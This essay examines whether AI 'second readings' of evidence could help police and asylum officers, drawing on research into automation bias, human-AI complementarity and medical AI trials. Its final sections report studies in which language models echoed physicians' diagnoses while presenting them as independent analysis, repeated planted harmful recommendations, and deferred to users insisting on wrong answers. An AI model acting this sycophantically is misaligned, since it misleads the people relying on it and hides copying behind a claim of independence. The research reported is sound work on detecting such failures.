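# AI second opinions for officers who gather and judge evidence, and the risk of relying on them too much

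## What an AI second reading is and why officers might want one

An AI second reading is an AI system's interpretation of evidence that an officer has already interpreted without the system's help. Officers here include police who interview witnesses, caseworkers who hear asylum claims and inspectors who visit workplaces. The officer first records a conclusion (the first reading). The AI system then processes the same transcript or file and produces its own conclusion (the second reading). The officer compares the two and records a final reading. Officers might want a second reading because a differing interpretation could expose mistakes while they can still correct them. The danger is that they will give up correct readings for wrong ones from the AI system.

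In an invented case, an asylum applicant tells one interviewer that police arrested him in March, and some weeks later tells another that police arrested him in October. The caseworker sees a contradiction and writes that the account is not credible. An AI system given both transcripts interprets them as describing two separate arrests. The transcripts don't settle which reading is right, but the applicant is still available, so the caseworker can ask him how many times police arrested him.

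### How errors enter the record

An officer who collects evidence decides what to ask, works out what the answers mean and writes some of it down. Supervisors and courts mostly see what the officer wrote. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it later affects findings of probable cause, pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. Maya Ellen Hertz, William Hamilton Byrne and Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen explain in Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025) that outside evidence is scarce in asylum cases, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the officer believes the applicant.

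Agencies also turn such records into statistics, and engineers train predictive models on them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its admission files from earlier years as training data. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so.

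Confirmation bias is one way errors get into a case file. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people diagnosing themselves with AI help, uses the psychologist Raymond Nickerson's division of it into biased search for information, biased interpretation of ambiguous evidence and biased memory. Biased search has long been a problem in police interviews. A Policing Insight article describes John Baldwin's 1992 Home Office study of more than 600 interviews with suspects in England and Wales, in which officers routinely worked from assumptions and sought to have them confirmed. The study is old, but the article says accusatory interrogation survives in many places.

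In the invented case, a caseworker who already doubts the applicant hears "October", remembers "March" and has little reason to ask whether there were two arrests. The transcript therefore doesn't include that question or the applicant's answer. A second reading can offer another interpretation of the two dates, but it can't supply the missing answer.

Officers also differ in how they judge cases. Ellen Hertz and colleagues, on Verfassungsblog, cite research that links asylum outcomes to the judge's political affiliation, experience and gender, and several scholars have likened national asylum systems to a "refugee roulette". *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that judges weigh information inconsistently from case to case, while an AI system lacks anything the judge knows that isn't in the data. Ideally each would make up for what the other lacks, but the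 review warns that judges may instead distrust the AI in general or rely on it too heavily.

Other errors arise before any interview starts, when police decide where to go and whom to stop. Zuiderveen Borgesius, citing Kristian Lum and William Isaac, notes that if police concentrate on certain ethnic groups and neighbourhoods, their records will over-represent both. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) describes a case from Chicago, where Rotaru and colleagues, who built a crime-prediction algorithm for the city, compared crime rates with arrest rates. When crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose too, but in poor neighbourhoods arrest rates fell without a matching fall in crime. Rotaru and colleagues attributed this pattern to stretched police resources and to officers' discretion in favour of wealthier neighbourhoods. A researcher whom Ziosi and Pruss interviewed said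 that several law enforcement agencies in Louisiana had targeted Latino people and recorded them as white on tickets to conceal the discrimination.

A second reading would do little about either problem. An AI system that processes one ticket has no information about the people police never stopped, and if it gets only the ticket, the word "white" is the only evidence it has. It can help only with errors of interpretation, where the information needed for a better reading is already in the file or one more question would provide it.

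### Where the idea comes from

The closest model for an AI second reading is the medical second opinion. No single text founded the proposal, but Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, make the fullest argument for having a machine give second opinions, and they cite an earlier proposal by Luxton. They sort second opinions by whether a patient, a physician or a rule initiates them. In German breast cancer screening, for example, a rule requires a second expert to check the first. An agency that wanted second readings would likewise have to choose whether the applicant, the caseworker or a standing rule initiates them.

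Kempt and Nagel argue that a physician can't resolve a disagreement with diagnostic software as she could with a colleague, by exchanging reasons until one of them gives way, because the software gives a recommendation without an expert's reasoning behind it. She must either adopt a conclusion she can't confirm or reject it without being able to say why, and she is responsible either way. Under their proposed "rule of disagreement", the physician proceeds if the AI confirms her diagnosis, and a second human gives an opinion if the AI conflicts too far with it.

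They were writing in 2021. A language model can now write out a case for two arrests and cite the supporting lines of the transcript, which the caseworker can check. That addresses part of their worry, because the caseworker can judge the argument regardless of what produced it, but the machine still has no responsibility for the outcome.

The rule also treats agreement as reassuring. In their reply *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand question this and argue for a "symmetry of burden of proof", under which a physician who goes along with the AI owes a justification just as one who overrides it does. The point is quite relevant to officers. If the AI had also read the two dates as a contradiction, the caseworker would have felt surer, but the applicant might still have been telling the truth about two arrests.

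*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models a less demanding arrangement, in which the decision-maker works through each case alone and consults the AI's recommendation and explanation only when she is uncertain. This gave encouraging results in simulation, and they improved as the strengths of human and AI became more complementary. The simulation did not account for the added work. Officers face a further problem. Confirmation bias produces confidence, so a caseworker who is sure that she has found a contradiction would never consult the AI.

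*Beyond AI advice* (2026) combines independent human and AI judgments by a fixed procedure and compares this with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. An agency that adopted this procedure would give its officers less control over the final judgment. That may suit a yes-or-no diagnosis better than a written finding about somebody's credibility.

Writing on refugee law, Ellen Hertz and colleagues reject AI as a substitute for the asylum decision-maker but think it could be useful as a critical aid. They suggest, among other things, a system that gives an alternative explanation for each possible outcome of a case, so that decision-makers have to second-guess the outcome they chose. They think newly appointed staff might use it while they learn the job. This is probably the closest published proposal to a second reading for officers, but the system makes the case for every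 outcome, whereas an AI giving a second reading chooses one.

Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*, propose using AI to lower decision-makers' confidence by showing them how uncertain their own predictions are. They argue that countries around the world have built their asylum systems to resolve uncertainty at the claimant's expense, so extra doubt would lead to more mistaken rejections. It would protect claimants only if the law resolved doubt in their favour.

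A second reading has an advantage here because it can raise a specific doubt about a particular finding. In the invented case, it casts doubt on the caseworker's finding of a contradiction, which helps the applicant. But if the caseworker had seen two arrests and the AI system a contradiction, the second reading would have worked against the applicant.

Officers can also be prompted to reconsider a case without AI. In *Have you considered the opposite?*, Fahsing, Rachlew and May (2023) told some of a group of 100 sworn police officers to consider the opposite of their hypothesis and gave the others no further instruction. They measured the alternative hypotheses that the officers formulated and reported a "promising debiasing effect". The participants were real officers, which is rare in this field, but this measure doesn't show whether their conclusions became more accurate. An AI second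 reading costs much more than an instruction, so it ought to produce better results.

### Tools that resemble a second reading

Most AI that officers use today does something other than give a second reading. Drafting tools turn the audio of an encounter into a police report. The Home Office's summarisation tool condenses asylum interviews, and Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) criticises it. In both cases, the officer sees the machine's selection of the material without first having to commit to their own reading.

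A summary may also fail to make people reconsider. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for medical emergencies on trained professionals. Those who saw an AI synthesis of the patient's information together with a recommendation made better decisions than those without AI. The synthesis alone made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. One explanation given in the paper is that a summary doesn't challenge people as a conflicting recommendation does, and that people under time pressure may look for evidence that fits their initial decision. The study tested only one type of synthesis, so a better one might still help.

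Risk scores are less like a second reading. A score is a claim about what someone will do or what sort of person he is, and an officer can't check it against a transcript, as she can check the claim that two dates refer to two arrests. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool overestimated how likely people were to reoffend, according to the University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's Gang Matrix, now discontinued, scored alleged gang members, and the Information Commissioner's Office criticised it for unfairly labelling young black men as high-risk.

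Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve criminal investigators at a British agency for *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*. The investigators described enormous volumes of data and wanted a system that would process it quickly, with people validating the output. This is a sensible answer to a backlog, but the machine's reading comes first, so there is no independent human reading to compare it with.

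Researchers at Washington State University have built an app that suggests questions to police at the scene of a domestic violence call, according to New Atlas' *AI legal agent designed to guide police during domestic violence calls*. This kind of tool might work alongside a second reading because it can influence what the officer asks, which a later reading of the file can't change.

### The experiment behind most of the evidence

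Researchers usually study AI advice with a judge-advisor experiment, in which a participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. A second reading follows the same steps, so the findings are directly relevant to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI and found that 20 used this sequence. Twenty also used novices, which calls for caution in applying the results to officers with years of interviewing experience.

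The method needs the first answer because someone whose final answer matches the AI's might have given that answer anyway. By comparing the first and final answers, a researcher who knows the correct one can tell two failures apart. Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. If police did arrest the applicant twice, a caseworker who sees the second reading and sticks to "contradiction" under-relies on it. If there was one arrest and the applicant invented the other, a caseworker who switches to "two arrests" over-relies on it. Outside the laboratory, nobody may ever find out how many arrests there were, and Ellen Hertz and colleagues regard this lack of a ground truth as the fundamental obstacle to AI in asylum decisions.

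Neither failure is the same as trusting the system too much or too little in general. Raees and Papangelis note that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will perform well while merely complying with it. Researchers want people to distinguish good advice from bad and act on the difference.

Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People may overlook signs of an error, or they may believe that the system's judgment is better than their own. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that public officials may also follow the computer because doing so can reduce their own responsibility. *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* reports that the risk is already documented in criminal investigations and that experts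 rely more on AI when its output looks confident and well formatted, as a language model's output nearly always does.

Anchoring is the influence that the first answer a person sees has on their later judgments. Time pressure seems to strengthen it. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which participants given 25 seconds per decision disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than participants given 10 seconds. Officers usually have longer than that, so the figures don't apply directly to them, but a caseworker with a full day of interviews may still feel short of time.

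In their summary for clinicians, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel foresee that physicians will be tempted to look at the AI's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. Recording her own reading first guards an officer against this, but she may then anchor on that reading instead. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* notes earlier research showing that people can become less willing to accept a recommendation when it arrives after they have made an initial decision. That reluctance helps when the recommendation is wrong, but a caseworker who has already written "not credible" may also defend that judgment against a correct recommendation.

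## Deciding whether a second reading can improve decisions

An agency choosing an AI system can't tell from accuracy alone whether the system will help its officers make better decisions. A second reading can correct an officer's mistake only if the AI is right about that case, and it can mislead her only if the AI is wrong about a case she had judged correctly. The agency needs to know how often each situation arises and how its officers respond.

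### The arithmetic of two readings

Suppose an officer and an AI system separately read 1,000 invented statements and judge whether each contains a contradiction. Each statement falls into one of four groups: both are right, only the officer is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the readings agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, and the officer has little reason to change her answer. The second reading makes a difference only when one is right and the other is wrong.

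How much difference it makes depends on two rates, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used to study people who diagnosed illnesses with AI advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first reading and a right AI in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first reading and a wrong AI in which the person keeps their own answer. Someone who relied on the AI perfectly would score 100% on both. The formula for the officer's final accuracy is:

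final accuracy = officer accuracy + (share where only the AI is right × relative AI reliance) − (share where only the officer is right × (1 − relative self-reliance))

Suppose the two rates are 64% and 65%, roughly what Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured among 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The officer reads 700 statements correctly, the AI reads 800 correctly, and both are right on 600. So only the AI is right on 200 statements, and only the officer is right on 100. She accepts the AI's correction on 64% of the 200, gaining 128 right answers, and keeps her own answer on 65% of the 100, losing 35. She finishes with 793 right answers, much better than her own 700 but slightly worse than the AI's 800.

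The table compares this system with a less accurate one and with one that is just as accurate but makes many of the same mistakes as the officer. In all three cases, the officer alone is right about 700 statements.

| AI system | Both right | Only officer right | Only AI right | Both wrong | AI alone | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 600 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 800 | 793 |
| Less accurate | 450 | 250 | 150 | 150 | 600 | about 709 |
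| Accurate, shares the officer's errors | 680 | 20 | 120 | 180 | 800 | about 770 |

The less accurate system corrects about 96 readings and spoils about 88, so the officer does a lot of extra work for nine more right answers. The system that shares her errors spoils only seven, but it can also correct fewer. Of the 300 statements the officer misreads, it reads only 120 correctly, compared with 200 for the other accurate system. An agency could easily end up with such a system if engineers trained it on the agency's own past decisions, since it might then learn to doubt statements in the same way its officers do.

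The formula assumes that officers keep their reading when the AI agrees with it, which seems nearly true in practice. With the counts from Chanda and colleagues, it predicts 614 right answers out of 736, and the physicians gave 608. In the other six cases, a physician apparently dropped a right answer that the AI shared.

The arithmetic also leaves out the officer's chance to ask another question. The applicant with two arrest dates might tell the caseworker that there was one arrest and that an interpreter misheard the month. Both readings would then have been wrong, and the final one would be right. The arithmetic is therefore better suited to officers who read a closed file than to officers who can still ask questions.

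### The break-even point

The AI helps as long as it corrects more readings than it spoils. At the rates above, it corrects 64% of cases where only the AI is right and spoils 35% of cases where only the officer is right. It therefore helps as long as the second kind of case is less than about 1.8 times as common as the first (0.64 ÷ 0.35).

The less accurate system only just passes this test, because 250 is about 1.7 times 150. Suppose another system is also right in 600 statements, but the officer is right in 500 of those too. Then only the officer is right in 200 statements and only the AI in 100, and her final score falls to 694, which is lower than if she worked alone. The two systems are equally accurate, so an agency that compared only their accuracy could not tell that one helps and the other harms.

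A stricter test is complementarity, also called synergy, which requires the officer and the AI together to do better than either does alone. The pair beats the AI when the cases where only the officer is right and she keeps her answer outnumber the cases where only the AI is right and she rejects its answer. At the same rates, this happens when the ratio of cases where only the officer is right to cases where only the AI is right is above about 0.55. The pair beats the officer when that ratio is below about 1.8, so complementarity requires a ratio between about 0.55 and 1.8. The accurate system in the table narrowly fails this test, with a ratio of 0.5.

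The less accurate system achieves complementarity, since 709 is higher than both 700 and 600, but an agency would still do better with the system that brings its officers to 793. Complementarity matters if the agency can let the AI decide alone, but the break-even is the more useful test when a human must make the decision.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use the same patterns of who is right and who is wrong to analyse complementarity. They show that it depends on humans and AI correcting each other's errors, and that it can survive some automation bias if those errors are sufficiently unrelated. In seven clinical case studies, they also found that people corrected the AI less when it was much stronger than they were, a "dominance trap" that could prevent complementarity.

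Real reliance rates shift with the AI's quality, which is a reason to distrust any calculation that holds them fixed. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people tell apart colds, influenza and dengue fever with two versions of an AI system, one of which had seen too many dengue cases in training. The skewed version disrupted people's ability to rely on the AI when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong, whereas the balanced version helped them improve over time. The participants were lay people recruited online, so the effect may differ in size for officers.

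Small shifts could matter a great deal near the break-even point. If officers using the less accurate system kept their own right answers only 50% of the time instead of 65%, their final score would drop from 709 to 671. People can also give AI too little weight. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did this and also treated AI predictions as independent of their own judgments when they weren't, so the AI didn't improve their average performance.

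An agency therefore can't borrow its reliance rates from dermatology, and my example rates shouldn't be the basis for buying anything.

 It would have to measure them with its own officers and the system it means to use.

### What pooled experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made the best-known attempt to measure complementarity across many experiments. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well humans and AI performed separately and together. The researchers expressed the resulting 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A positive value means the combination did better.

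Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by a fairly large margin (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, combinations also did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they seemed to do better (g = 0.19), but there were only 34 comparisons and the difference could have been chance. Judging whether two dates conflict is a decision task, so the decision-task result is the relevant one for a second reading.

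The results also depended on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When humans were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic above. If the officer is the better reader, officer-only-right cases outnumber AI-only-right cases, and the pair beats both parties until the ratio reaches 1.8. If the AI is the better reader, the pair has to exceed 0.55 to beat it, and if the AI is much better, there are too few cases where the officer can contribute.

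Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another explanation: people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. People detecting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI's answer. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI.

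These findings are partly out of date, because most of the systems were not generative AI and none of the experiments were published after June 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted, as these show no clear effect in either direction.

The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The agents found 420 eligible papers. As before, combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the second figure is based on far fewer comparisons. Removing outlying experiments shrank the loss to g = −0.20.

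The newer figures warrant some caution because the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and because smaller experiments reported larger benefits over humans alone, which can be a sign of publication bias. But two largely separate sets of studies, of rather different technology, support the same conclusion. I would be surprised if an agency achieved complementarity simply by buying a better model.

 

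Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the pessimism goes too far. They re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study gave people a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. People can hardly learn when to trust the AI under those conditions. In the ten studies that did give feedback, human–AI combinations tended to do better, especially if the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combinations clearly did worse than the better of the two working alone.

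None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten studies may explain the difference. If feedback does explain it, officers are at a disadvantage, because their ordinary work resembles the experiments without feedback. A caseworker, for example, rarely finds out how many times police arrested the applicant. An agency could partly make up for the lack of feedback by training officers on practice files with known answers.

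### A second human, the AI alone or a fixed rule

A second human reader is the obvious alternative, and the same arithmetic applies. If two caseworkers trained in the same office and share its suspicions, they will often make the same mistakes, and the second will add little. But she can explain her view to a colleague and take responsibility for it. A second human reader is also expensive, and breast screening programmes that rely on two readers are already short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

 

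Letting the AI decide alone would give the most correct answers with either of the accurate systems in the table. The table's examples are invented, but trials with physicians provide some evidence for this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is old now, but *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians working with AI again did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

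An agency can justify handing a decision over to an AI only if it knows that the AI is more accurate than its officers. For asylum claims, it usually has no correct answers to compare against, and better models don't solve that problem. Somebody also has to answer for the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that improvement over the human alone is a sensible measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, and asylum decisions are a good example.

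The agency could instead keep both readings and combine them by a fixed rule, so nobody has to decide which to believe. Berger and colleagues consider it well documented that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments can give better results than either alone. Campagner and colleagues analyse two simple rules: report a finding only if it appears in both readings, or report it if it appears in either.

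Which rule works better depends on how common the finding is. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 statements contain a real contradiction, the officer and the AI each judge 80% of both kinds of statement correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Each alone is right about 800 statements. Counting a contradiction only if both flag it gives the right result for 896. Counting it if either flags it gives the right result for 704, because this rule produces more false alarms among the 800 statements without a contradiction. If 800 statements contained contradictions instead of 200, the two results would be reversed.

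The two kinds of mistake harm different people, so total accuracy isn't the only consideration. Requiring both the officer and the AI to see a contradiction cuts false findings from 160 to 32 but raises missed contradictions from 40 to 72. An asylum agency that worries most about rejecting genuine refugees might accept that trade. The gain would shrink if the AI shared the officer's errors. A rule also can't account for the details of a particular case, such as a poor interpreter.

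A rule can also decide who looks at a case again and leave the finding to people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Kempt and Nagel similarly propose bringing in a second human when a physician and an AI disagree. This kind of rule seems to suit officers better than one that settles the finding, because a colleague can go back to the transcript or ask for another interview.

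### Evidence from breast cancer screening

The best evidence from real-world use comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography screening. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

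Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and Sánchez reports that their reading workload fell by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some might never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers, those missed by screening and found before the next round or within two years, is a better measure.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI support didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and the results rule out a rise that large. Screening with AI support also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared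 with 73.8% with standard screening, and was equally good at clearing healthy women.

Whether this benefits patients is not fully settled. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites as a sign of real benefit that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis. More evidence should come from England, where a trial involving nearly 700,000 women over three years began in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

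MASAI shows that people working with AI can match or beat two people in routine service. It is weaker evidence for the kind of second reading proposed for officers, because the radiologists had the software's help while they read, so there was no independent first reading. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone. Its results therefore can't be used to work out how often only the radiologist or only the AI was right.

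A caseworker's task also differs from a radiologist's. A radiologist looks for one disease in an image, and biopsies and later diagnoses reveal most of her mistakes. A caseworker judges what someone said through an interpreter about events that nobody else may have recorded. In this respect, her work is more like the diagnostic reasoning in which GPT-4 failed to help physicians.

Officers might still borrow MASAI's way of assigning readers. An agency that can't afford two caseworkers for every claim could use the AI's reading to decide which claims get a second caseworker. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists that makes this approach attractive in medicine, and backlogs would make it attractive to asylum agencies too. The risk falls on applicants whose claims the AI and the first caseworker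 misread in the same way, because the two readings would agree and no second caseworker would see the file.

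## Keeping the two readings independent

Agreement between an officer and an AI system is useful evidence only if neither could have copied the other. If the caseworker reads the AI's interpretation of the two arrest dates before forming her own, she may agree with it only because she read it first. The same problem arises if the AI system receives her finding of "not credible" along with the transcripts.

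The invented figures for the accurate AI system show how much harm copying can do. The officer and the system agreed on 700 of the 1,000 statements, and 600 of those shared readings (86%) were right. Suppose the system instead repeats the officer's reading on half of the statements, spread evenly, and works independently on the rest. They now agree on 850 statements, but only 650 of those readings (76%) are right. The officer alone is right 70% of the time, so the AI's agreement adds little. Copying also removes half of the cases in which the AI would have corrected her, so her gain from the second reading falls from 93 right answers to about 47. She couldn't notice this, because she would only see the two readings agree more often.

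### When the officer sees the AI's reading first

Anchors influence people more when they come before the evidence. *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a preprint, reports an experiment in which people used background information to estimate a quantity and saw a high or low number either before or after that information. When the number came first, their estimates ended up 51% as far from it as the true value was, compared with 68% when it came afterwards. A caseworker who opens a file and finds the AI's interpretation on top is in a similar position to the people who saw the number first.

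AI summaries have a similar effect. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four Amazon products after reading an AI summary and customer reviews, in either order. The summary influenced people more when they read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Participants called the reviews more helpful even though the summaries sometimes swayed them more. This suggests that an agency can't find out whether a summary influenced its officers just by asking them, though rating consumer products is very different from judging an asylum claim.

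Seeing an answer first also makes people less willing to admit they don't have one. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7%. A caseworker who can't tell whether there were two arrests ought to ask the applicant, but she is less likely to ask if the AI has already given her an answer.

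*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* provides the closest example from policing. Participants thought a candidate looked more like the perpetrator when they saw a higher similarity score, supposedly from the software, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. All the candidates were presumably innocent, yet 74% of participants identified one of them as the perpetrator.

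Professionals seem better at resisting the AI's influence. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and a list of 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The gap was wider for findings the AI flagged as present, with 71% agreement in the first group and 65% in the second. After seeing the AI's output, the second group revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed.

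That study is now mainly of historical interest. Its AI was an image classifier that took only the X-ray as input, so only the radiologist could anchor on the other's reading. A language model takes in whatever text its user supplies, including the user's conclusion.

### A trial of both orders

The main trial comparing the use of a language model before and after giving one's own answer is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially prompted version of GPT-4. The 27 in the AI-first group pasted each case into the system and could read its analysis before giving their own. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted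 in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

In both groups, the system could also show where the two analyses agreed and differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so it doesn't show that order is unimportant. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different. Everett and colleagues also report a median of 89.5% for the AI, and 90% in their abstract, but 87% is the figure comparable to the other averages.

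The 75% comes from the AI-second group's own first answers. No group reconsidered its cases without AI, so some of the rise from 75% to 82% may be due to taking a second look.

Order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and the recommended next steps, which are the parts a physician acts on. The AI-first group did 8.9% better on these parts, and chance is a less likely explanation here, although this was one of several secondary comparisons. The AI-second group also improved after seeing the AI's analysis, with scores on these parts rising in 36% of cases and falling in 8%. All but one of the drops were by a single point out of four.

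Nobody can count the equivalent falls in the AI-first group, because those physicians gave no answers before seeing the AI's. An agency that lets its officers see the AI's reading first couldn't count such falls either.

### When the AI receives the officer's reading

The system was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But the person running the trial sessions noticed from the transcripts that its analyses in the AI-second group looked suspiciously like what the physicians had written.

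Everett and colleagues therefore compared 58 cases, 29 from each group. In the AI-second group, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases. In the AI-first group, where the AI had no physician's answers to copy, this happened in only 3%. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Although the check was small, used only two of the six written cases and came after the trial, the gap in diagnoses is very large.

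It also has a simple technical explanation. A language model computes its output from all the text in its input. An instruction to disregard a passage adds text but doesn't remove the passage.

Some of the same researchers have since tested the effect on a much larger scale. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran 61 published medical cases through 21 configurations of eight models, with and without a physician's reasoning in the input. They also used GPT-4o to rerun the cases from the earlier trial, with and without real physicians' answers. The AI's list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's in 8% of runs without those answers and 79% of runs with them, although the instructions again told the model not to mimic the physician.

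The effect on accuracy depended on whether the physician was right. The AI's list became 20 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the correct diagnosis when the physician's list included it, and 5 points less likely when the physician had missed it. That drop was 30 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated most of the harmful next steps that the researchers had planted in the physician's plan, including 78% of those that expert raters thought could cause death.

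The 20-point gain is not a good reason to share the officer's finding with the AI, because the physician already had the right diagnosis in those cases, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain was probably just repetition. A second reading is most valuable when the officer is wrong, and in those cases sharing her finding does damage. It also invites false confirmation, in which the AI's agreement makes her surer of her mistake.

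An agency shouldn't rely on the better results from newer models, though they are encouraging. Fourteen of the 21 configurations did significantly worse after input from a mistaken physician, even though the cases had medical answers that a strong model could work out for itself. The credibility of an applicant's story is a much more open question, so a model may be more easily swayed from its own reading.

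### Whether sycophancy is the cause

Everett and colleagues link the copying to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with views its user has expressed. Developers train chat models partly on how people rate the models' answers, and if people prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. The check of 58 cases can't confirm this explanation, because it measured only how much the lists overlapped.

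Some of the later results do fit it. Lopez and colleagues added a sentence in which the physician admitted she was unsure, and the three models they tested this on returned to the correct diagnoses that mistaken input had made them drop. The physician's list hadn't changed, so the models were responding to how firmly she seemed to hold her view.

In another test, a simulated physician insisted on a wrong diagnosis after the model had chosen the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 deferred to her in 43% of runs when she gave reasons and in 74% when she gave none. This makes sense if the model treated a bare assertion as the word of an authority, but would be strange if it were weighing her arguments. GPT-5, by contrast, deferred far more often when she gave reasons.

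There are also good reasons for doubt. A model may give less weight to an unsure physician's view because her uncertainty is evidence that she is wrong, as a sensible colleague would. Lopez and colleagues themselves distinguish the copying from sycophancy. A user can notice when a model tells her she is right, but these models included the physician's diagnoses in what they presented as their own analysis. *Bias by Necessity* suggests instead that whatever a model processes early influences what comes later. People anchor on numbers even when they aren't trying to please anyone, and models might do something similar.

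Putting the same wrong conclusion in the file without attributing it to the user could separate the explanations. If the copying continued, a tendency to agree with the user would be very unlikely to be the only cause.

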